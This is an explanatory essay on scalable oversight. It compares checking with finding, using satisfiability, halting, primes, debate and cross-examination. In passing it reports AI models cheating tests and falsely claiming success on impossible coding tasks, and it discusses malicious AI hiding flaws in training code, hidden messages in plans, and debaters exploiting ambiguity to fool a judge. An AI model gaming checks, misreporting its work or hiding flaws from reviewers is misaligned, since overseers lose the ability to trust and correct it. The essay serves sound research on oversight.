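# Checking and finding in AI oversight: what a judge who can only check can and cannot establish

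## Checking, finding and the problem of overseeing stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. Most proposals in the field assume that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Jan Leike's 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* uses code review as an example. Suppose a language model has written an entire code base, and a programmer reviewing it misses a subtle bug. A second model then points to one line and supplies an input that makes it do the wrong thing. The programmer can now confirm the bug she missed by tracing that input through the line and seeing the wrong result.

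Finding, also called generation, means producing an answer, argument, premise or flaw that nobody has yet put forward. Checking, or verification, means deciding whether one already put forward is correct. In the example, the second model did the finding and the programmer did the checking. The line and the triggering input form a witness, a piece of information that makes a true claim quick to check. The programmer is the judge, the limited overseer (human or model) whose verdict settles a dispute or supplies a reward. A verifier is any procedure or model that checks. Every judge is therefore a verifier, but some verifiers, such as a program that tests whether a file is well formed, are not judges.

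Her check establishes only that this bug exists. She has learned nothing about whether the rest of the code is sound unless she has some reason to think the second model would have found the other bugs too. Leike likewise notes that the programmer can verify any bug the assistant reports, but the assistant may not report them all.

### A small formula and three classes of problem

Complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve, has an exact version of this contrast. The standard example is satisfiability. Take three variables, a, b and c, each of which is either true or false, and this formula:

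(a ∨ b) ∧ (¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ c)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The task is to make each variable true or false so that all four bracketed clauses are true. Three variables with two values each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 assignments, and only one works, so a finder who tries them one by one may have to try all eight.

Suppose somebody gives the checker the witness, in which a and c are true and b is false. The checker looks for one true term in each clause. In the first clause, a is true. In the second and third, ¬b is true. In the fourth, ¬a and b are both false, but c is true. This takes six look-ups, and no assignment could take more than nine, because the formula has only nine terms.

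At this size the difference in work hardly matters, but each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, while each extra clause adds only its own few terms to the check. With 100 variables and 400 clauses of three terms each, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments, and checking one takes at most 1,200 look-ups.

A finder can do better than this blind search. In the small formula, the second and third clauses together force b to be false, and the other two values follow immediately. Practical solvers often succeed on very large formulas by using shortcuts of this kind, but no known shortcut works quickly on every formula.

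Three classes of problem make the comparison general. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a working assignment is such a witness. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem alone doesn't need a witness.

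PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and, as far as anyone knows, a great deal more. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go as an example. A strong opening move does not serve as a witness, because to confirm that it wins, a checker would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on to the end of the game.

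Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. As of late November 2026, nobody had proved this. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about which polynomials a computer can evaluate efficiently by addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have long regarded as a "warmup" for the original problem. It does not imply P ≠ NP, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

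Even a proof that P ≠ NP would be of limited help to oversight. It would show that every fast method of solving satisfiability fails on some formulas, but those formulas may or may not resemble the ones that come up in practice. Also, a person reading a research paper or a policy proposal isn't running a polynomial-time algorithm with a known definition of "correct". Irving and colleagues describe their own complexity-theory arguments as only analogies, which seems right.

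### Why training needs a checker

The asymmetry matters for AI because training needs a source of feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that feedback could come from. In Go, the rules supply it. For driving, a human can watch and give a rating. For designing a transit system or making economic policy, there is no clear source, because one person can neither do the task nor understand enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt. Economic growth several years later could serve as feedback, but a model would learn very slowly from it.

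A trainer who only has to recognise good behaviour can train a model to do things she could never do herself, whereas a model that learned from her demonstrations would mostly learn to match her. Jan Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on this point in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A person gives feedback on outcomes, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback and then supplies the rewards for training. The paper explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. It is less definite about what "easier" means. An easier task could take less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or it could be easier in a sense closer to the formal notions of complexity theory. These can differ, since a check might need only one insight and still take a year of labour.

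A weak checker does more damage in training than in an ordinary review, because training reinforces whatever the checker passes. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. As training went on, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly rated highly, and because the model was frozen, nobody was correcting the mistake.

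### Leike's principle

Leike later gave the assumption its best-known wording, "evaluation is easier than generation", which heads a section of his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He presents it as a very general property. In his examples, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and companies judge their employees' work in far less time than the employees spend doing it. He also cites P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, begins with the same motivating idea, expressed as solutions that are easier to verify than to find.

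Leike's most quantitative example is academic peer review. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about twelve hours in total. Yet separate review committees reach the same accept-or-reject decision on 77 per cent of papers. The reviews provide real information for the effort involved, but less than that figure suggests. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's acceptance rate, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also does not establish that a decision is correct, since reviewers who share a blind spot will agree on the papers it affects.

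Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the principle holds for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. He names exceptions, such as cryptography, and warns that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to check than ordinary ones. His plan depends most on the principle holding for alignment research, because he wants AI systems to produce that research while humans concentrate on evaluating it. He concedes that the evidence from sports and smartphones doesn't establish that this will work.

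In mathematics, checking is now clearly ahead of human understanding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude and admitted that he didn't yet fully understand it. The proof is written as code for Lean, a program that checks that each logical step follows.

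A person with Lean can thus have good grounds for accepting a proof that she could not have found or followed. But, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, Lean verifies only the steps that lead to the formal statement at the start of the file, not whether that statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis. A person has to judge that. Economic policy, security work and most research outside mathematics have no counterpart to Lean.

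### Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling

Three proposals, all from 2018, try to extend a judge's reach to tasks that she cannot check alone.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two strong models give answers to a question and then take turns making statements, and a judge picks the winner. Each model earns reward only at the other's expense, so each has an incentive to expose the other's errors, and the dispute should narrow to a claim that the judge can decide directly. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. With perfect play, such a game can in theory settle any question in PSPACE.

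In amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues, a human splits a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. No outside score guides the process, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the human divides questions and combines the answers.

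Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a person first trains a model on tasks that she can judge unaided. She then uses that model to help her judge a second model on a harder task, and repeats the process for still harder tasks. To train a model that writes novels, for instance, she might use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of early assistants grow as the chain gets longer.

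### Three questions inside one principle

All three proposals require checking to be easier than finding. That phrase covers several conditions, and a proposal can meet one but fail another.

Whether checking is easier than finding may depend on the task. As far as anyone knows, it is easier to check a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem than to find one. A bug is also plainly easier to check than to find when the report gives the line and the input that triggers it. Nobody has shown that checking a claim about the long-run effects of an economic policy is easier than working out those effects.

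A check depends on someone supplying what it needs, and a judge who could recognise a witness is no better off if nobody can find it. The programmer needed the line and the input, and she could not have produced them herself. Someone who relies on Lean needs the right statement at the top of the file. In a debate, the judge may have to accept premises she cannot test, and the honest debater, who defends the correct answer, has to find the flaw in the opponent's argument before the judge can recognise it.

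Checking and finding are harder to tell apart when learned models do both. In the satisfiability example, finding is a search through an enormous space and checking is a short fixed routine. But a neural network that grades answers may have learned from much the same data as the network that wrote them, or it may be the same network with a different prompt, so it can miss an error for the same reason that the error was made. Researchers have to measure how much better such a model is at checking than at answering on each task, and they couldn't infer it from a proof of P ≠ NP.

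## When checking is easier than finding, and when it is not

The argument for relying on a checker has four premises:

1. For a wide range of tasks, checking an answer takes less work than finding one.
2. The work that people want to hand to AI systems resembles those tasks.
3. An overseer can refuse any answer that she is unable to check.
4. Somebody will supply whatever she needs in order to tell a good answer from a flawed one.

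Together they would let a weak overseer direct a much stronger system. All four hold when the task is to satisfy a formula, but each fails for some of the work overseers care about.

### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, denies that checking is easier than finding as a general rule. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. People who spend a lot of time on P and NP come to feel that checking is easier in general, he observes, but they have learned only that it is easier than finding among problems where checking is easy. He calls this "rather a less impressive claim".

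His counterexample is about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Writing a program that halts is easy, since one instruction to print "hello" will do. But no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose there were such a procedure, H. A programmer could then write a program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will halt, D loops for ever, and if H predicts that D will loop, D halts. H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist.

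Several readers pointed out that the comparison is a little unfair. Wentworth's writer can choose any halting program, but his checker has to handle every program that anyone might write. An overseer has one output to judge, and she can reject it. In a reply to Wentworth's post, Christiano imagined asking for a program that halts and receiving one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, which halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. He would say "try again" rather than try to work out whether it halts, and a cooperative programmer would send one that obviously does.

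Wentworth answered that the programmer may not be cooperative. A programmer optimising against the overseer will look for a program that seems obvious to halt but doesn't, and the overseer will then have no reason to send it back. Christiano granted that such tricks are possible, but he expected that another person could point out the trick and that he would then see it. His defence of checking therefore relies on a second finder able to spot what the first one hid.

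Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about the everyday evidence. Christiano thinks that most people's intuitions come from ordinary delegation, where it is easier to review a paper than to write one and easier to tell that software is useful than to build it. Wentworth replied that people select for problems that are easy to check, because that work is the easiest to outsource and so the most likely to be profitable. An example in Leike's own essay, *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, supports Wentworth. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out what is in the bottle, and Leike notes that many supplements lack the advertised benefits or contain contaminants. Smartphones are a better product partly because buyers can compare them. Anyone who generalises from successful markets and professions is therefore relying on examples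 where checking already works.

Whether checking is easier than finding also depends on how good the check must be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat. That threshold is reasonable in training, where penalizing only some bad outputs can still make cheating a losing strategy, but it is much too low for a single irreversible decision, such as whether to release a dangerous system.

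### "There is" and "for all"

Whether checking is easier than finding depends largely on the logical form of the claim. "This code has a bug" can be shown with a witness, which is a line and an input on which the code goes wrong. "This code has no bug" is a claim about all lines and all inputs, so a single bug would refute it, but no obvious short piece of evidence would establish it.

The only assignment that satisfied the formula in the previous section made a and c true and b false. Adding the clause (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) rules that assignment out, so all eight assignments now fail. In this case, a short argument proves it. The clauses (¬b ∨ c) and (¬b ∨ ¬c) force b to be false, (a ∨ b) then forces a to be true, (¬a ∨ b ∨ c) forces c to be true, and the new clause fails. But nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof, and most complexity theorists believe that some have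 no short proof. The class coNP contains the questions in which every "no", rather than every "yes", has a witness that a computer can check quickly.

One reader of Wentworth's post applied these classes to oversight. Checking that a plan is free of hidden messages resembles a coNP problem, because seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that nothing is hidden there. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world is closer to PSPACE, because the answer depends on everything that could follow, as it does for an opening move in Go.

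Even a "there is" claim can lack a usable witness. "This program halts" means that there is a step at which the program stops. Anyone could confirm the claim by running the program up to that step, but the step may be too far off for any computer to reach.

Software security illustrates both forms. Wentworth claimed that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. He then applied the principle to finding vulnerabilities, because a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm, and AI systems can write such reports. After looking at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he thought laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly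 once somebody pointed them out.

Wentworth wasn't reassured, because if people cannot recognise a flaw even when somebody shows it to them, they would rarely notice it as a counterexample. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes known. If he cannot follow Alice's reasoning about a vulnerability, she can still prove her point by breaking into the system. This is a good answer for software, but it helps less with claims that nobody can test by demonstration, such as a forecast of how an untested AI system will behave.

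Suppose an AI system reports bugs in a program one at a time, and the programmers fix each one until the reports stop. The programmers then know only that one reviewer found nothing more. How strong this is as evidence that the code is sound depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each bug, independently of the others, and the code started with ten bugs, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The evidence is even weaker if the reviewer has some reason not to report the bugs it finds.

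A theorem about all whole numbers covers infinitely many cases, so nobody can check them one by one. But mathematicians can write a finite proof that covers them all, and a checker then only has to confirm that each step is valid. The proof assistant Lean does this mechanically. A human referee can show others any gap they find, but they may also miss one, so finding no gap doesn't establish that the proof is valid.

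The difference would matter a great deal if an AI system wrote mathematics faster than people could referee it. Suppose it produced several hundred manuscripts, some with Lean proofs and some without. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, a reader would only have to judge the formal statement, as with the Riemann Hypothesis. For the others, expert referees would have to check every step themselves, which could take months for one long paper.

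### Two secret primes

Sometimes a short witness exists, but only the producer has it. One reader thought products of two primes were a better example than halting programs, and a small case shows why.

Alice secretly picks the primes 61 and 89 and multiplies them to get 5,429. She gives Bob the product and claims that it has a factor between 50 and 70. If she also gives him 61, he can confirm the claim with one division. If she doesn't, and he knows only that the number is a product of two primes, he has to try the primes in that range (53, 59, 61 and 67) until one divides it.

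Now Alice claims that 5,429 has no factor between 65 and 85. This is a "for all" claim, and Bob, working alone, would have to rule out 67, 71, 73, 79 and 83. But Alice can settle it quickly too, by revealing the number's two prime factors, 61 and 89. Every number has only one prime factorisation, so the factors of 5,429 are 1, 61, 89 and 5,429 itself, and none of them is in the interval. Bob only has to multiply 61 by 89 and confirm that both are prime, which fast tests can do.

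With 300-digit primes, Alice's multiplication still takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Bob can't realistically answer his question without her help, because no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer factor such a 600-digit product in a reasonable time. He can't avoid factoring by asking only about intervals. If he had a fast way to tell whether a factor lies in a given interval, he could keep halving the range and find the factor after about 1,000 questions.

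Alice knows the factors because she chose them, so she doesn't have to be cleverer than Bob or own a faster computer. A dishonest debater can exploit the same advantage. How easy checking is also depends on what the checker has received. It is about as easy as multiplying if the checker has the primes, but with only the product, it is far harder than the work that produced it.

### What the producer knows

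Christiano calls the corresponding difficulty in AI the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to evaluate an output even though the system that produced it may know relevant things that she doesn't. In a simple case of plagiarism, a model that is supposed to write an original story instead takes one from an obscure magazine and changes the names and some of the wording. The model needs to remember only one story, but the judge may have to search everything ever published to catch it. Being better read than the model overall won't help her if she has never seen that magazine.

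A judge can easily confirm that a story is copied if she is shown the original. The model may be able to produce the original, but a model that earns reward for apparent originality has no incentive to. The judge could require a list of sources with every story and check each one, but she could not confirm that the list was complete. A second copy of the model might recognise the story, since it learned from the same texts. It would not help with Alice's primes if the first copy had picked them at random during the task, because the second copy would never have seen them.

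Hidden flaws in AI systems can be harder to detect than plagiarism. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, that someone who trains a model can plant a flaw in it that no feasible test will detect. Leike gives a hypothetical example from alignment research, in which a malicious AI system writes training code and secretly manipulates the code's source of random numbers. A reviewer who doesn't know that this kind of attack exists would find nothing wrong with the code.

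Leike, who strongly defends the principle that checking is easier than finding, also leaves open whether it holds when the reviewer cannot safely run what she is checking. If code may contain something that breaks out of its sandbox (the sealed environment in which it is supposed to run), she cannot simply run it to test it. He concedes that she might then find it easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to discover the hidden flaw.

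### What makes a task easy to check

For ordinary, non-adversarial tasks, the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives five conditions for easy verification:

- everyone agrees about what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- it is possible to check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
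- the check can rank solutions to the same problem instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the conditions for verifiability, except that they did not rank solutions by quality. Researchers made up for the lack of ranking by averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems.

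Tasks differ quite sharply in how hard it is to check an answer compared with finding one. A completed sudoku is far easier to check than to produce. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but checking whether it benefits the general population would take years.

One of Wei's best cases is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them. On one problem, it looked for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. A program can quickly check that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, so all five conditions hold. The check establishes that an arrangement of this size exists, but not that it is the smallest possible. AlphaEvolve can make progress without proof of that, since any arrangement smaller than the previous record is an improvement.

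Similar care is needed with Wei's claim that any layperson can quickly verify that a website such as Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site stores her password securely, which she would probably count as part of working properly.

Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests does for a programming exercise. Somebody still has to find the answers or think of the tests beforehand. This work is worthwhile when many people attempt the same problem, but it cannot be done for research questions that nobody has answered yet.

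### Can people check alignment research?

Leike's plan needs alignment research to be checkable, but Wei's conditions make that look doubtful. Alignment researchers disagree about which work is good, and the available measurements may not track what they care about. Leike argues that pessimism on this point is uncomfortable to accept, because if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again.

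In the discussion of Leike's 2022 proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant thought that checking was more likely to be harder than finding. He argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. His example was AES, a widely used encryption standard. He said that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks a good system must withstand, and that they still cannot prove it secure. Christiano replied that it is still easier to recognise a good cryptosystem, or a good attack on one, than to invent it. Both points can be true, because the comparison depends on whether one counts the decades the field spent learning how to check. Alignment researchers have not yet had those decades.

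In the same discussion, Wentworth objected that training a system to produce proposals that look promising to a reviewer also trains it to produce proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that only a small fraction of the documents that look like good alignment proposals are good. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers, supposing that 2²⁰⁰ proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A randomly chosen promising-looking proposal would then have a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, which is less than one in 10³⁰.

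Christiano thought that this argument proved too much, because it applies equally to human authors and hardly depends on the reviewer's skill. Neither people nor AI systems draw proposals at random. He preferred to ask whether an author would find it easier to trick the reviewer or to do good work. Tricking her is easier in a short evaluation, but he expected good work to quickly become easier in a long one where well-informed critics point out flaws. This question seems better than counting documents, but his answer assumes that the critics can find the flaws.

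Wentworth also argued that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have precise formulations of their main concepts, which alignment still lacks. Christiano placed alignment somewhere between mathematics and fields that rest on complicated judgements, and added that a good formulation is itself easier to recognise than to invent.

Leike thought it unlikely that humans can reliably avoid accepting bad alignment proposals. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that humans with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He cared much less about mistakenly rejecting good proposals than about accepting bad ones, because more computing power can always produce more candidates.

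Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, rejects the plan for a different reason. By Christiano's account, he is confident that any AI system smart enough to help with alignment will inevitably be trying to kill people. Christiano finds this unconvincing and says Yudkowsky has never really explained it. If Yudkowsky is right, though, every proposal comes from an adversary, and the results about hidden flaws matter much more than experience reviewing honest colleagues.

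A reviewer can investigate whether the author is an adversary separately from examining the work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how it was produced. A detective who believes a detailed and consistent alibi is using both, because she has examined the story and also assumes that the suspect could not have invented one so good. A superintelligence could invent one, so the same alibi from it would be very weak evidence.

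Human researchers regularly benefit from evidence about process, because they usually have grounds to think a colleague is trying to do good work. Carlsmith suggests two ways to get such evidence for an AI system. Researchers can study how a model behaves on problems they can check and see how well its good behaviour carries over to harder ones, or they can examine its internal workings for signs of deception. A model that deliberately misled them could spoil both kinds of evidence, so he treats ruling out such deception as a separate and especially important task.

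Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Normal science relies on experiments and on formal methods such as mathematics. What he calls conceptual research has neither, so people can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating experimental alignment research, where scientists can run tests quickly and inspect every part of the model. He worries most about work such as threat models and overall safety arguments, since people have a poor record of settling disputes of that kind.

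In the LessWrong comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a critic argued that experiments don't remove the problem. He had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would have confirmed both numbers. In his view, one of them rested on an unstated assumption about what it measured, and somebody had to think of that. When he asks an AI system whether a paper is missing a key idea, he can usually verify an idea it names, but he can't verify an answer that the paper looks good. Carlsmith agreed that normal science needs such thinking, but he expected the same difficulty to arise in biology and AI development, giving companies strong commercial reasons to overcome it.

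A mistake in those fields usually wastes time and money, and later work can correct it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that alignment can't rely on later correction, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. Their argument doesn't assume deliberate sabotage, because if training rewards research that human reviewers approve, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Current failures are often easy to spot. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify.

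They also describe a failure that checking each study separately would not reveal. If ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that theory has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and every study fails when it is wrong, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5 per cent. Even if every study reported its own uncertainty correctly, a reviewer who treated the ten as independent would be far too confident that the model was safe.

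## How two debaters extend what a judge can check

A judge can't easily confirm that a program has no bugs, but she can confirm a single bug once somebody shows it to her. Debate uses this by rewarding a second model for finding one. When one debater makes a claim about all cases, the other has an incentive to find a case where it fails, and the judge only has to examine that case.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday, with Alice proposing Alaska and Bob proposing Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate after Alice's objection might have chosen Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate should therefore continue until one side has nothing left to say that could change the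 judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

Each statement answers the one before, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. That keeps it short, since the debaters never list everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures. But the path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both debaters made the strongest available statement at every turn.

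### A two-move debate

A small formula shows how the work divides. Alice claims that there is a choice of a and b such that, for all choices of c and d, this formula is true:

(a ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d)

Alice chooses a and b, Bob sees her choice and chooses c and d, and the judge checks whether the formula is true for those four values. Alice wins if it is, and Bob wins otherwise.

Alice should make a true and b false. Then a satisfies the first clause and ¬b satisfies the second, so nothing Bob does can make the formula false. Every other opening loses. If Alice makes a false, Bob makes c false and the first clause fails. If she makes a and b both true, Bob makes c true and d false, and the second clause fails.

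With a third clause, (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d), Alice's good opening also loses, because Bob can reply by making d true. Bob now has a winning reply to every opening, so Alice's claim is false. The claim covers 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, but the judge looks at only one combination and at most eight terms. If Alice and Bob had 100 variables each, the judge would still look at only one of about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations.

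The judge can check that combination perfectly and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose that, with the third clause in place, Alice makes a true and b false, and Bob carelessly makes d false. All three clauses are then true, so Alice wins the debate with a false claim because Bob failed to find the reply that would have refuted her.

### Longer debates and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues work out how far this can go by replacing the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. Alone, the program can settle questions in P. In what they call direct judging, one model supplies a witness and the program checks it, which settles questions in NP. A debate with one move each, like the one above, reaches a level beyond NP, and each further move adds another level. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can settle every question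 in PSPACE.

The proof uses a standard theorem that every PSPACE question is equivalent to a formula with polynomially many alternating "there is" and "for all" choices, followed by a quick check. Alice makes the "there is" choices, Bob makes the "for all" choices, and the judge does the check.

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many primes there are below some large number. In a small version, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice now claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges 9 to 12. She claims one in 9 to 10 and one in 11 to 12, and he challenges 9 to 10. Alice must then say which of the two numbers is prime. If she says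 9, the judge divides it by 3 and Bob wins.

In each round, the judge only has to confirm that Alice's two counts add up to her previous one. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all the primes up to 2³⁰⁰ would take about 300 rounds. But Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is false. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps to count the primes up to 2ⁿ, which for n = 300 is about 10⁴⁵ steps, more than any real computer could perform.

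Optimal play assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and always find a winning move if one exists. Training would have to produce debaters that come close to this, which Irving and colleagues hope is possible but leave to experiments to test. The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. However long two models debated whether a coin landed heads, the judge would learn nothing unless somebody showed her the coin.

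### Human judgement as an oracle

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any PSPACE question by asking random questions of a single powerful but untrusted prover. The prover can convince the judge of a true answer but will almost certainly fail to convince the judge of a false one. If this worked for human judges, a second debater would be unnecessary.

Shamir's method turns logic into algebra. True becomes 1, false becomes 0, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With a = 1 and b = 0, the last expression gives 1, as it should. The judge can also put in other numbers, which is very useful for catching lies even though the results have no meaning as logic. For example, a = 3 and b = 5 gives −7. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree 10 or less, agree at no more than ten points. If the prover sends the wrong polynomial and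 the judge tests it at a number picked randomly from a million, the chance of missing the lie is at most ten in a million.

This only works if the judge can evaluate the whole calculation at points such as a = 3. That is easy for a known formula. But suppose one step is to ask a person whether a medical study has a clear flaw. She can answer, but nobody can write down a formula for how she decides. A computer stores her question as a string of 0s and 1s, so a string containing a 3 doesn't encode a question she could answer.

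Researchers therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a source they can query but not inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that Shamir's theorem is false when computations can consult an arbitrary oracle, but debate still reaches PSPACE. The two debaters choose their moves as before, and the judge consults the oracle only about the final position, where the question is one a person can answer.

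A result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as claiming that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. That seems right when the judge is a person, but it is too strict for mathematics written in Lean, where the checker is a program whose code anyone can read. Relativising is also only a minimum requirement, because the basic model assumes that the oracle always answers correctly, while real people may answer wrongly or not at all.

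### Cross-examination

Debates between people often fail because words, unlike the symbols in a formula, are ambiguous. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe physics debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019. In one of them, a debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub it floats in overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice with the air inside it. The claim about displacement was true only under one reading, and the overflow followed only under the other. The debater switched to whichever reading suited the part under attack.

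The same trick works with primes, as in this adaptation of a simpler example of theirs. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). She says three are in the range up to 5 and two are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the count of two is right, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, only 7 is left and the count is wrong. When her opponent attacks the addition, she can say "between" excludes 5, and when he attacks the count, she can say it includes 5.

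Barnes and colleagues use cross-examination to deal with this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater from just after she made her claim, before she knew which part he would attack. He can ask the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. He learns which part of the argument to attack if copies consistently give the same answer, and can show the judge the contradiction if their answers vary. The copies can't communicate, so they can't agree on a story. Under the group's rules, he could ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show. Copying a debater is easy with a language model, but the group had to approximate it with people, for instance by planning teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers without having heard the rest of the debate.

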